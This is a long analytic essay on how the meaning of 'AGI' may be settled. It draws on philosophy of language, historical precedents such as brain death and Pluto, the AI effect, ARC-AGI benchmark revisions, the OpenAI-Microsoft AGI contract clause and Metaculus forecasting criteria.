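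Something similar could happen with AI. Most people first met a capable general system as a chatbot, which could talk about almost anything but remembered little from one conversation to the next. If the first one had instead been a household robot that couldn't speak but learned any chore after watching it once, people might have made quick learning the mark of machine intelligence, and later dismissed the first chatbots as talking encyclopaedias. This is speculation, and the analogy is loose because the islanders all met planes in the same way. Programmers, schoolteachers and radiologists are meeting AI quite differently, so they may not settle on the same meaning.

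In a later book, *Wandering Significance* (2006), Wilson described how scientific words often develop. In the philosopher Matteo De Benedetto's summary, people extend a word to a new kind of case because this is useful, and only afterwards work out what it refers to there. They may then revise their account of the older cases to match.

The word "reasoning" may be at the first of these stages. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) discusses the paper that popularised "chain-of-thought" prompting, which gets a language model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. That paper leaves open whether the model is "actually 'reasoning'", but its title says the method elicits reasoning. *Strategic Polysemy* objects that such usage keeps the psychological force of a word while avoiding the commitments that normally come with it. If so, the people who build and sell the systems have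 unusual influence over how everyone else first describes them.

The purposes people use a word for will also affect how its meaning changes. The talk *Evolving Minds* gives the example of "understanding", which people use to decide whom to trust. A student who can explain a proof fluently can usually also spot an error in it. If fluent explanation turned out to be a poor guide to a machine's reliability, people would have a practical reason to stop treating it as a sign of understanding in machines, even if they still did so with students.

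### What did people mean beforehand?

Wilson suggested that, before any plane arrived, "ave" partly referred to birds and partly to flying things. On this view, a sentence is true if it is true on both readings, false if it is false on both, and otherwise neither true nor false. "Some aves are tasty" was true. "All aves lay eggs" was neither, since it is true of birds but not of everything that flies.

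This gives sensible results when applied to AGI. "There was no AGI in 1997" is true on every serious reading of the term. "There is AGI in 2026" is true on some readings and false on others, so it would be neither true nor false until speakers settled on one reading.

Jackman prefers a bolder answer, temporal externalism, the view that later use helps determine what people meant earlier. On this view, if the islanders end up applying "ave" to flying things, then "ave" meant flying things all along, even when used by a neighbour of Edwin's who died before the first plane came.

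The view is less strange if one accepts that the meaning of a person's words already depends on other people. Someone who knows almost nothing about Thales can still refer to him, because their use of the name traces back to people who knew more. Jackman argues that if past speakers help determine what a word means, it is arbitrary to exclude future ones.

*Temporal externalism, conceptual continuity, meaning, and use* (Jackman, 2020) gives a real example, the word "gold". Platinum used to pass the standard tests for gold. By the time chemists could tell the two apart, in the eighteenth century, platinum made up a tiny part of the supposed gold supply, so they treated it as something that people had mistaken for gold. The huge South African platinum deposits were not found until the 1920s. If that platinum had been in circulation before modern chemistry, people might have called both metals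 kinds of gold, just as jadeite and nephrite are both kinds of jade. Yet people today assume that a merchant who spoke of gold in 1650 meant only gold, not gold or platinum.

The usual objection is that what a person meant in 1650 can't depend on what chemists did a century later. Jackman replies that nothing travels backwards in time. If John buys a lottery ticket on Monday and it wins on Saturday, then he bought the winning ticket on Monday, although nobody could have known it. This answers the worry about causation, but someone can accept it and still think that what people mean, unlike whether a ticket wins, must be fixed when they speak. Jackman concedes that there may be no conclusive reason to prefer his account to Wilson's.

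Two limits on temporal externalism matter for AGI. The first is that later speakers can settle only a question that earlier use left open. "Girl" once meant a child of either sex. People who called boys girls then were not mistaken, since the word only later changed its meaning. The second is that later use can't settle the question if the community splits. If half of the islanders had settled on birds and the other half on flying things, neither choice would determine what their ancestors had meant. Likewise, if economists, AI developers and philosophers each keep their own sense of "AGI", what people meant by it in 2010 will remain indeterminate.

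### Replacing a concept openly

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap offered a way to avoid the question of what the old word meant. He called it explication, the task of "transforming a given more or less inexact concept into an exact one" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The new concept replaces the old one for some purpose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, it should be similar to the old concept, more exact, more fruitful, and as simple as those aims allow. Carnap allowed the two to differ considerably. Biologists, for example, did well to adopt a concept of fish that excludes whales, because it supports many more generalisations than "animal that lives in the sea".

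An explication is a proposal to use a familiar word more exactly, so it can be better or worse but not true or false. Chollet's definition of intelligence and Legg and Hutter's formula make most sense as explications. Using one explication to design research and another to write economic policy involves no contradiction. A contradiction arises only when somebody establishes a claim under an exact definition and then announces it using the everyday word, as if the two meant the same.

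### Three precedents

Until the middle of the twentieth century, if a person's breathing, heartbeat or brain function stopped, the other two stopped within minutes. A doctor who found no pulse could declare death without asking which of the three mattered. Mechanical ventilators, which spread through hospitals in the 1950s, could keep oxygen flowing in a patient whose brain had been destroyed, and the heart, which generates its own rhythm, would go on beating.

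In August 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School, chaired by the anaesthetist Henry Beecher, proposed irreversible coma as a new criterion for death. Doctors were to check that the patient did not respond to anything, did not move or breathe unaided, and had no reflexes, and to repeat the tests at least 24 hours later. A flat recording of the brain's electrical activity would help to confirm the diagnosis. The committee gave practical reasons for the change, saying that such patients were a burden on their families and on hospitals, and that the old criterion caused controversy when surgeons wanted organs for transplants.

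Doctors had discovered that these patients would never recover, but calling them already dead was a decision, and not everyone has accepted it. In 2013, doctors in California declared a 13-year-old girl, Jahi McMath, dead under the brain criterion. Her family moved her to New Jersey, where the law allows religious objections to that criterion, and she remained on a ventilator there until 2018. For more than four years she was legally dead in one state and alive in the other, although the two states did not disagree about any test result.

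Waismann once gave "a heavenly body revolving round the sun" as a stock example of a definition of "planet". Shapiro and Roberts remark that the example now looks unfortunate. The word's meaning had already changed more than once. The ancient Greeks used it for the lights that wandered among the fixed stars, including the Sun and the Moon but not the Earth. Copernicus's followers added the Earth and removed the Sun. Astronomers added Ceres in 1801 and dropped it some decades later, when they had found many similar bodies between Mars and Jupiter.

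Pluto, discovered in 1930, also lost its status as a planet. From 1992 astronomers kept finding other icy bodies beyond Neptune, and in 2005 they announced one that seemed larger than Pluto, later named Eris. They could hardly call Pluto a planet and leave out Eris. In August 2006 the International Astronomical Union considered a draft definition that would have recognised twelve planets, including Ceres and Eris. About a week later its members voted instead for a definition that requires a planet to orbit the Sun, be massive enough for gravity to make it nearly round, and have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. Pluto fails the third condition, which left eight planets.

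Nobody learned anything new about Pluto during that week. In 2015, by contrast, measurements from a spacecraft showed that Pluto is slightly wider than Eris after all, though Eris is heavier. That discovery changed what astronomers believed about the two bodies but didn't affect the meaning of "planet".

The measurement and definition of temperature improved together over some two centuries, a process the historian and philosopher Hasok Chang traces in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). People first judged temperature by touch. The first instruments showed only that something had become hotter or colder, and people trusted them because they agreed with touch in obvious cases. People later came to trust the instruments over touch. Lukewarm water feels hot to a hand that has been in ice and cold to one that has been in hot water, but the instrument gives the same reading for both.

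Assigning numbers to temperatures was harder. Makers marked the freezing and boiling points of water on their thermometers and divided the space between into equal degrees. But when a mercury thermometer read 50, an alcohol one read about 44. To find out which liquid expanded evenly with temperature, an experimenter would already have needed a correct thermometer. In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault avoided this problem by comparing thermometers of the same type with each other. Mercury thermometers made with different glass gave different readings at high temperatures, while the readings of air thermometers were much closer to each other. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then defined temperature by means of an ideal heat engine that nobody could build. He and James Joule used ordinary thermometers to measure how far real gases depart from the ideal, and corrected gas thermometers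 accordingly.

*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that AI research needs a clear notion of intelligence for the field to be coherent. The history of temperature is a partial counterexample, since physicists made progress for generations without a clear notion of temperature, and that progress gave them one. This worked because thermometers agreed more closely as they improved. Tests of machine intelligence haven't yet come to agree in this way. GPT-5, for example, did much better on Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains than on abstract puzzles. If future systems' scores on different tests come closer together, temperature will be the right model. For now, the concept of AGI looks more like the concept of death, because in both cases technology has separated things that used to go together, and many people have a practical interest in where the line falls.

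### Could discovery settle it?

The most serious objection to the argument is that intelligence may be a natural kind, a category that exists in nature whatever people say about it. The philosopher Hilary Putnam held that "water" refers to whatever has the same underlying nature as the stuff in rivers and lakes. People used the word correctly for centuries before chemists discovered that this nature was H2O. By analogy, "intelligence" would refer to whatever produces intelligent behaviour in humans, and cognitive scientists would eventually find out whether the machines have it. No decision would be needed, and the fourth premise would be false.

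Researchers might find a single mechanism behind human learning, planning and language, and discover that some AI systems have it while others only imitate its results. Most people would probably accept that this settled what AGI means, and they would be right to. But the objection assumes that there is one such mechanism, and there may be several, some of which the machines share.

Even successful science can leave people to choose what a word should mean. Chemists know everything relevant about jade, and they found that the word covers two minerals. Putnam wrote that "importance is an interest-relative notion", though he thought the properties that mattered were normally the structural ones. For intelligence, it is unclear what the relevant structure would be. A computer might qualify if the structure is some pattern of information processing, but no computer would, however capable, if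 it is the biology of neurons. A brain scan can't show which of these structures people ought to care about.

Some critics of AI argue, without investigating the systems, that AI can't really think because thinking is something machines can't do. *Climbing Mountains We Cannot Name* objects to this argument. The objection is fair because the argument presents a decision about the word as a finding about the machines. It is no better to argue that a system must be thinking because its makers call its output reasoning.

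### Could someone just stipulate a meaning?

*On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) defines intelligence as the ability, given examples of a concept, to generate more examples of it. By this definition, ChatGPT is intelligent with respect to pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli, provided that judges can't reliably tell its pictures from the originals. The definition is clear and testable. Read literally, though, its informal wording might also count a photocopier as intelligent, and few people who ask whether a machine is intelligent want to know whether it can copy documents or imitate a studio's style.

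Getting other people to adopt the definition is harder. In *On Travelling Concepts*, Stokhof (2025) asks philosophers who want to redesign concepts who has the authority to do so and how they will persuade anyone to use the result. The astronomers had an international union already in charge of naming things in the sky, yet some planetary scientists still call Pluto a planet. The Harvard committee had prestige, and American states later wrote the brain criterion into law. No organisation has comparable authority over "AGI", and the companies with the most influence over the word have money at stake in whether it applies.

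Stipulation works well when a few people need a meaning for one purpose and agree on it, but it leaves some open texture. The 2006 definition of "planet" covers only bodies that orbit the Sun, so it does not apply to the thousands of planets that astronomers have found around other stars.

### A new meaning or a new belief?

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing predicted that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting anyone to contradict them. He expected both educated opinion and the use of words to have changed. Either change could lead people to call machines thinkers. Their beliefs have changed if they do so because they have found out what the machines can do. But if "thinking" has come to cover any sufficiently complex computation, the meaning of the word has changed, and people may believe the same things about the machines as earlier generations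 did.

One way to tell a change of meaning from a change of belief is to describe a machine in full, without using the term "AGI", and ask whether it qualifies. Suppose a lawyer said in 2010 that a program able to pass the bar exam would be AGI. Such programs now exist, and she says they aren't AGI. She may have changed what she means by the term, or she may have assumed in 2010 that anything able to pass the exam could also learn the job, as people who pass it generally can. To find out which, someone could have asked her then about a program that passes the exam but learns nothing from a year in a law office. If she would have refused to call that program AGI, she still means the same thing by the term and has changed her mind only about what the exam shows.

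For most old statements about AI, there is no record of what the speaker took for granted, so it is often impossible to tell whether someone has changed the meaning or corrected a mistake. That includes many alleged cases of the AI effect, the tendency to stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it.

### Judging an old forecast

Suppose two people bet in 1995 on whether astronomers would find a tenth planet by 2010. In 2005 NASA announced the discovery of Eris as the tenth planet, but a year later astronomers adopted a definition that excluded both Eris and Pluto, leaving eight. The person who bet on a discovery should still win. By saying "tenth", both sides showed that they were counting Pluto, and it is hard to think of a sensible reason to count Pluto that wouldn't also apply to Eris. The 2006 definition is irrelevant because the wording of the bet already rules it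 out.

A forecast about AI should also be judged by the forecaster's own definition, if there is one, even if the word has since changed meaning. If there isn't, the surrounding claims may show which meaning was intended. Someone who wrote in 2015 that AGI would arrive by 2030 and put most office workers out of a job was evidently thinking of the economic definition. A machine that learned new games faster than any human but did not put most office workers out of a job would not make that forecast right.

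A forecast of "AGI by 2030" that doesn't define AGI is harder to score. It would be clearly right if the systems of 2030 satisfied every meaning of the term that was current in 2015, and clearly wrong if they satisfied none. If they satisfied only some, it would be most honest to list which ones, without calling the forecast right or wrong overall.

Under temporal externalism, a meaning of AGI agreed in 2035 might show what the forecaster had meant all along, but this may depend on why people agreed on it. Jackman's *Temporal Externalism, Deference, and Our Ordinary Linguistic Practice* argues that changes in use affect what earlier speakers meant when people make them because they have learned something, but not when they make them for convenience. The Harvard committee adopted its new criterion for death at least partly for convenience. Suppose a doctor in 1960 predicted that a patient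 on a ventilator would be dead by Friday, and on Friday the patient's brain had ceased to function but the heart was still beating. The prediction was wrong by the standard that doctors used at the time. Likewise, if governments or companies adopt a definition of AGI because it is convenient for taxes or contracts, it will be a poor guide to what anyone predicted in 2015.

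## When changing the test is fair and when it is an evasion

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter credited the computer scientist Larry Tesler with an early statement of the AI effect, the idea that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. People usually cite the effect to accuse skeptics of repeatedly moving the goalposts. The accusation is sometimes right, but people also replace tests for good reasons. A driving examiner who finds out that pupils have memorised the exam route can fairly pick a new one, because this doesn't change what counts as driving.

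### Chess, Go and conversation

In 1950 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote one of the first papers on programming a computer to play chess. He wrote that because most people thought skilful chess required thinking, a strong chess program would force them either to admit that machines could think or to narrow their concept of thinking. Eight years later the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour.

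In 1979, Hofstadter predicted that no program that could only play chess would ever beat everyone at it. He thought the programs that could would have general intelligence, and that one might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and preferred to talk about poetry.

Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, had no such interests. It examined up to 200 million positions a second, scored them with a formula that its engineers had tuned with help from grandmasters, and chose the move with the best outcome against strong replies. People play differently. In the 1940s the psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players to think aloud, and found that grandmasters didn't look much further ahead than other strong players, but mostly noticed the good moves sooner.

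In February 1996, after Deep Blue won one game against Kasparov but lost the match, Hofstadter told the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. He compared the machine's play to flying without flapping one's wings. Deni Ellis Béchard wrote in Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* that after Kasparov lost to Deep Blue in 1997, chess "suddenly became less important in the intelligence discussion".

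Attention moved to the board game Go. In July 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might take a computer a hundred years or more to beat people at it. People gave their reason for choosing Go in advance, though the change looks like moving the goalposts. A chess player typically has about 35 legal moves and a Go player about 250, so Deep Blue's kind of search was hopeless in Go. Nobody knew how to write a good formula for scoring a Go position either, and strong players said they relied on intuition.

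In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, by four games to one. Its neural networks had trained on human games and on games against itself to recognize promising moves and judge which side was likely to win. DeepMind reported that an earlier version had examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue did. AlphaGo therefore had something like the intuition that Go was supposed to require, and anyone who dismissed it as brute force was wrong about how it worked.

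AlphaGo still couldn't do anything except play Go, and later Go programs turned out to have a weakness that is hard to imagine in a human champion. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to look for flaws in KataGo, which plays far better than any human. They found that KataGo could fail to defend a large ring of its stones when its opponent was about to capture it. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, exploited this weakness to win 14 out of 15 games against a top program.

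People had treated fluent conversation as a sign of intelligence for even longer. In 1637 René Descartes argued that a machine might utter words but could never arrange them to answer sensibly whatever people said to it, as even the dullest person can. In 1950 Turing compared his test to an oral exam, which shows whether a student understands something or has learned it "parrot fashion". Language models learned to converse by predicting the next word across more text than anyone could read in many lifetimes, and then by training on which answers people prefer. GPT-4.5 passed a version of Turing's test in 2025, and Béchard observed that this barely made the news.

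A friend of Béchard's suggested that if someone took today's systems back to 1995, most people would consider their intelligence humanlike. He is probably right, but those people would have assumed that a machine that could hold a conversation could also learn a job, and they might have changed their minds after using it for a few months.

### Do people change the standard to protect themselves?

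Hofstadter has argued that people dismiss an ability as mechanical to keep humanity special. The Stanford psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin became interested in the same possibility when AlphaGo was winning. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) reports that they noticed people discussing such milestones often sounded defensive and turned to what AI couldn't yet do.

Santoro and Monin listed twenty human attributes. AI shares ten of them to some extent, such as using logic, using language and remembering things. The other ten seemed distinctively human, such as having a sense of humour, holding beliefs and feeling love. A survey of 200 people confirmed the division. About 800 others then read either an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about the remarkable attributes of trees, and rated how essential each of the twenty attributes was to being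 human. Those who had read about AI gave the distinctive attributes higher ratings. Simmons does not say how large the difference was.

The finding held up in further experiments, including one that checked whether participants were just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Nearly 5,000 people took part in the four experiments, according to Santoro and Monin's summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. They collected the data in the months before ChatGPT made language models familiar, so people who use them regularly might react differently now.

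Santoro and Monin called their result the "AI Effect", but it differs from the effect Tesler described. They expected people who read about AI to rate logic and language as less essential to being human, and this didn't happen. That is also a different question from what counts as intelligence. Someone can think that love matters more to being human than logic does and still call a logical machine intelligent.

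There seems to be no direct replication, but a related study did find a downgrade. *Our tools redefine what it means to be us* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 920 Chinese participants. In one, some participants read that robots such as ChatGPT had reached a remarkable level of agency, meaning abilities such as planning, communicating and thinking. They then rated these abilities as less essential to humans than participants who had read nothing did (4.65 against 5.01 on a seven-point scale), a moderate difference of a little under half a standard deviation. However, the scale ran from "more essential for robots" to "more essential for humans", so people who had just read that robots can plan might have moved towards the robot end without considering planning any less essential to humans.

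Other experiments found that AI can also blur the distinction between people and machines. Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2024) reported in *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind* that participants considered thinking and feeling less uniquely human after seeing a language model's answers. In *AI-induced dehumanization*, machines with social and emotional skills led people to rate humans as less human, although machines with superhuman abilities produced a contrast instead.

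The evidence for a defensive motive is mixed. Even strong evidence of one wouldn't show that a particular change of test was wrong, because someone who is relieved to conclude that chess doesn't require thought may still be right.

### Four questions

The cases suggest four questions to ask when somebody rejects a test that a machine has just passed.

1. Did anyone hold the old test to be sufficient? If people treated it as one requirement among several, they can ask for the others without changing their standard.
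2. Did the machine pass by a route that breaks the link between the test and the ability? The best evidence is a failure at something that the ability should make easy. A description of the mechanism isn't enough, because any mechanism sounds mindless in enough detail, including the firing of neurons. Monin complained to Simmons that people dismiss AI as "just mimicry and pattern matching" while ignoring that humans learn by imitation too.
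3. Would the new standard exclude ordinary humans? A standard that most people fail can't be the standard for human-level ability.
4. Did people announce the change before the result? If so, the result can't have motivated it. A later change may still be fair, since some flaws only come to light when a machine exploits them, but it needs support from something other than the fact that the machine passed.

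Newell, Shaw and Simon came close to treating a successful chess machine as sufficient evidence of human-level intelligence, and Hofstadter thought that a champion program would have to be generally intelligent. Deep Blue showed that it wouldn't, since it could beat Kasparov but couldn't hold a conversation or even play draughts. Whether the standard that replaced chess was fair to humans depends on which one people adopted. Ordinary people easily meet a demand to do many different things, but not the list Béchard mocked, which also requires a machine to solve doctoral-level mathematics, write prizewinning fiction and make a fortune on the stock market.

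Shannon warned in 1950 that people might narrow their concept of thinking, but most of those who downgraded chess as a test of thinking did so once computers played it well. Hofstadter's change of mind still looks like a correction, because he had published a prediction specific enough to be proved wrong and admitted that it was. Someone who had called chess the summit of human thought, and after 1997 claimed never to have been impressed by it, would be evading the result.

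The Turing test is a harder case. Turing considered "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and proposed his game as a replacement for the question, not as one requirement among several. Many others accepted it as the main benchmark. But some philosophers rejected it long before any machine could pass. John Searle did so in 1980, and Ned Block did in 1981, when he imagined a machine that would pass by looking up every reply in an enormous table. They can dismiss the 2025 result without changing their position.

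For everyone else, the answer depends mostly on the link between conversation and the abilities that usually accompany it in people. That link is weaker in machines. An AI that can explain how to run a shop may still fail at running one, as happened in San Francisco. Some link remains, because the same models can also write working software and solve problems they haven't seen before. Turing also had in mind an oral exam in which an examiner keeps probing a weak answer, rather than a short chat. Longer and more expert questioning is therefore a fair correction, provided that ordinary people could still pass. It would also be fair to require the machine to learn a job over several months, but if the question is whether it is at human level, requiring an original scientific discovery would be unfair.

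People who once accepted a test and now reject it should admit that a machine did something they had thought required a mind. If they don't say what they got wrong, they have no more reason to trust their next test than the last one.

### ARC-AGI, versions 1 to 3

The makers of ARC-AGI, the puzzle benchmark based on Chollet's definition of intelligence, change their test on purpose. In version 1, a solver usually sees three pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Version 2 has the same format but harder rules. Version 3 consists of 135 small games without instructions, so players have to work out what the controls do and how to win.

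| Version | Launched | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2019 | 20% (best entry in a 2020 competition) | 87.5% (OpenAI's o3, December 2024) |
| 2 | 2025 | 24% (best entry in the 2025 competition) | 91% (best entry in the 2026 competition) |
| 3 | 2026 | Below 1% (leading models at launch) | Nearly 100% (GPT-6 Astra with one harness, September 2026) |

The scores come from different puzzle sets and computing budgets, so they are only roughly comparable. Buntz (2026) reported the launch scores for version 3 in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, and Faisal (2026) reported the latest competition results for version 2 in *ARC Prize 2026*.

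A critic could take this table as an example of the AI effect. Béchard complained that people raise the standard each time AI meets it, and ARC Prize has now done so twice. Chollet originally called the benchmark ARC, and the letters "AGI" came later, to distinguish it from other benchmarks with the same name. The new name makes matters worse because it invites people to think that passing the test proves AGI. Gary Marcus, who is skeptical of most claims about AGI, felt the need to deny this in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He wrote that success on the test is impressive but "despite the name of the task" isn't proof of AGI.

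The makers say the same revisions show the method working as intended. Each version is an attempt to find tasks that are still easy for people but hard for AI, and by the criterion Chollet set out in December 2024, AGI will have arrived when such attempts fail. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) presents the revisions as a way of driving the remaining gap towards zero. The essay *Summits and Goalposts* defends such changes more generally and calls the usual complaint about goalposts "too quick". It compares the changes to false summits, where a climber reaches what looked like the top and sees higher ground behind it.

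The makers' position does well on two of the four questions. When they launched version 3, they said that a full score would not prove AGI, and before most of the results in the table came in, Chollet had announced the policy of looking for new tasks.

They also have some evidence that the link between test and ability had weakened. Chollet and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think grids of plain numbers without mentioning ARC-AGI or colours. The model's reasoning nevertheless used "green" for 3 and "magenta" for 6, matching the benchmark's own colour scheme. Its training data evidently included a lot of ARC-AGI material. Chollet and colleagues concluded that a model can now become overfitted to a whole style of puzzle, even if it was never trained on the puzzles in the private set. They couldn't measure how much this had raised the scores.

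ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives a clearer example from replays of version 3. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 moves while working from the false premise that a click teleported its character. The second level required the real rule, and the model never recovered. Anyone who saw only the first level would have concluded that the model understood the game.

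Competition entries raise a similar doubt about who deserves the credit. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system, built on an open-source model, that scored 87% on version 2 and 76% on version 3 on the public leaderboards. During the games, the system kept files of confirmed rules and rejected hypotheses, which is a form of learning. But Frieder attributed the scores to many separate design and training choices, so some of the skill came from an engineer who knew what the test would be like.

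It is less clear whether the new versions would exclude ordinary humans. In version 2, between two and ten members of the public tried each task, and the makers kept tasks that at least two of them solved, so a task that eight out of ten people failed could have stayed in. In version 3, the human baseline for each level is the median number of moves among the players who completed it, which leaves out everyone who gave up. An average person would probably not get full marks on either version.

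The next version could be a bigger problem because ARC Prize is considering how to test "recursive self-improvement and open-ended innovation". Few people have ever come up with a major innovation, and none can redesign their own brain, so failing such a test wouldn't show that a machine was below human level. Chollet's criterion also requires the tasks to be easy for regular humans. A benchmark for these abilities could still be very useful.

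That criterion also has a weakness, because nobody can prove that no such task exists. But a long, well-funded search that found nothing would be good evidence, and ARC Prize has been willing to report results that contradicted its predictions. It had expected machines to keep needing more moves than people, even in games they could solve. When GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than people on most levels, the foundation published the failed prediction along with the score.

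### When the line moves the other way

People can also lower a standard so that a machine meets it. Musser observed in 2026 that researchers used to redraw the line between human and machine intelligence whenever a machine reached it, whereas companies now try to collapse it. Companies may gain customers and investors by announcing AGI, so a lowered standard deserves as much suspicion as a raised one.

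It can also be fair to lower a standard, for example by dropping the requirement that a machine match the typical specialist in every field, or by dropping a timed test of drawing circles with a mouse.

The same four questions apply with small changes. Someone who declares a system to be AGI because of one test should check whether the test's makers considered it sufficient. For ARC-AGI-3, they had said in advance that they didn't. The question about ordinary humans becomes whether the lowered standard would also admit ordinary machines that everyone had agreed to exclude, such as Deep Blue. Timing also matters. A company that dropped reliability from its definition just after finding its model unreliable would need a better reason than the model's other scores.

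It also helps to imagine the opposite result. Suppose a company has always defined AGI by the work a system can do, but now announces AGI because its model solves unfamiliar puzzles better than people. If the model had instead taken over most office jobs but failed the puzzles, the company would presumably have announced AGI anyway. In that case, the public learns very little from the announcement, because either result would have led to it.

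## Fixing the meaning in advance: contracts, bets and forecasting questions

An announcement of AGI is more informative if the speaker committed to a criterion before the result was known. Companies, bettors and forecasters have all tried to write such criteria and faced the same trade-off. A machine can meet a precise criterion without having the ability the criterion was supposed to detect, or miss it for a trivial reason. A loose criterion avoids both problems but makes the outcome depend on the judge.

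### The clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and provided computing infrastructure in exchange for access to its technology, according to The Daily Star's *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*. OpenAI limited that access to what it called "pre-AGI technologies". The programmer Simon Willison's *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026) traces this limit through the companies' later announcements. Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology once AGI arrived, and OpenAI stated on its website that its own board would decide when that had happened.

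The contract became public only in 2026, as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the contract defines AGI in nearly the same words as OpenAI's charter. The charter's undefined "most" does little harm in a mission statement, but in a contract it gave OpenAI a reason to read the word generously and Microsoft a reason to read it strictly.

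The two companies later added a financial threshold. The Information reported in December 2024 that, under a 2023 agreement, AGI would require systems with the "ability to generate" the maximum total profits owed to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder described this as an addition to the charter's definition and noted that OpenAI was losing money and expected no annual profit until 2029.

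The threshold makes sense as protection for investors, who would get their money before they lost their access, but it is a poor sign of AGI. Google's parent company made about $100 billion in 2024 alone, mostly from advertising, and a real AGI might earn little if several companies had one and competed on price. The threshold was also less precise than it looks, because it depended on what a company's systems could earn, and accounts show only what they have earned.

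In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that "an independent expert panel" would have to verify any declaration of AGI. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until that verification or through 2030, whichever came first. It would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI.

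The panel addressed OpenAI's conflict of interest but left the definition vague. OpenAI did not say who the experts would be, how the companies would choose them or what standard they would apply. The Decoder pointed out that Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" two months earlier. He and OpenAI's chief scientist also planned to have a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and to "define what that means" when the time came.

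OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement with Microsoft in February 2026 that the contract's definition of AGI and the process for determining it had not changed. Two months later the companies amended the deal again. Under the terms that OpenAI (2026) published on 27 April, its payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", up to a total cap. The share stays at 20 percent, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. The new terms mention neither AGI nor the panel, and Willison concluded that the clause was no longer in effect. None of the three announcements named a panel member, and there is no sign that the companies ever appointed one.

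OpenAI and Microsoft solved their problem by replacing AGI with a date and a sum of money. The date, 2030, can be verified without a panel. This worked because the companies only needed to know who would pay whom and for how long, which didn't really depend on what intelligence is.

### Two forecasting questions

Metaculus is a website where people forecast events, and published criteria determine how each question is resolved. Since 2020 it has hosted two questions about when somebody will devise, test and announce a new kind of AI system, one for the first "weakly general" system and one for the first "general" system. Each question has four criteria, and a single system must meet all four.

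| Question | Criterion | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | The contest has not run since 2019 |
| Weakly general | Score 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader can tell what a pronoun refers to | A model reached 90% on the original set in 2019 |
| Weakly general | Reach the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | GPT-4 reached about the 89th percentile in 2023, but its training data are secret |
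| Weakly general | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Leading developers rarely test their models on it |
| General | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try hard to unmask the machine | Nobody appears to have held one that meets the terms |
| General | Assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari racing car from written instructions, using suitable robotic hardware | Nobody appears to have demonstrated it |
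| General | Average 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, with at least 75% in each | Leading models passed 90% on average in 2024 |
| General | Solve 90% of the interview-level programming problems in a dataset called APPS at the first attempt | Developers have moved on to harder tests |

*How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* describes the weaker set as tasks that a typical college-educated person could complete easily. Several are now outdated. The Loebner contest ended without anyone winning its silver prize, so somebody now has to decide what would count as an equivalent test. The site's administrators have tried to do this using old transcripts in which judges gave the chatbots Winograd schemas. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) considers the Loebner criterion the hardest of the four because it is the only one with an opponent who adapts.

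The limit on SAT exams was meant to stop developers from training a system on the test, which was reasonable in 2020. Language models now train on so much of the internet that almost all of them have probably seen more than ten of these exams. A model could therefore fail the criterion even if it is excellent at mathematics.

In 2024 Aryo Gema and colleagues found errors in 57% of the MMLU virology questions they checked, including many wrong answers in the key. A machine that answered every virology question correctly might therefore score below the required 75%.

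A developer could also meet the question's requirements too easily, by training an existing language model specifically on Winograd schemas, SAT mathematics and *Montezuma's Revenge*. The result would be one system, as the question requires, but it would be no more general than before and might be worse at everything else.

The stronger question can also be resolved in looser ways. In Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a prediction market, somebody can demonstrate a system that meets all the criteria, its developers can make a "confident credible statement" that it is able to, or a committee of the question's author and two AI experts he chooses can decide by majority vote that it does. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in September 2026 that "we're there", but his remark would not count as such a statement because he was talking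 about AGI in general and not about specific criteria such as assembling a model Ferrari.

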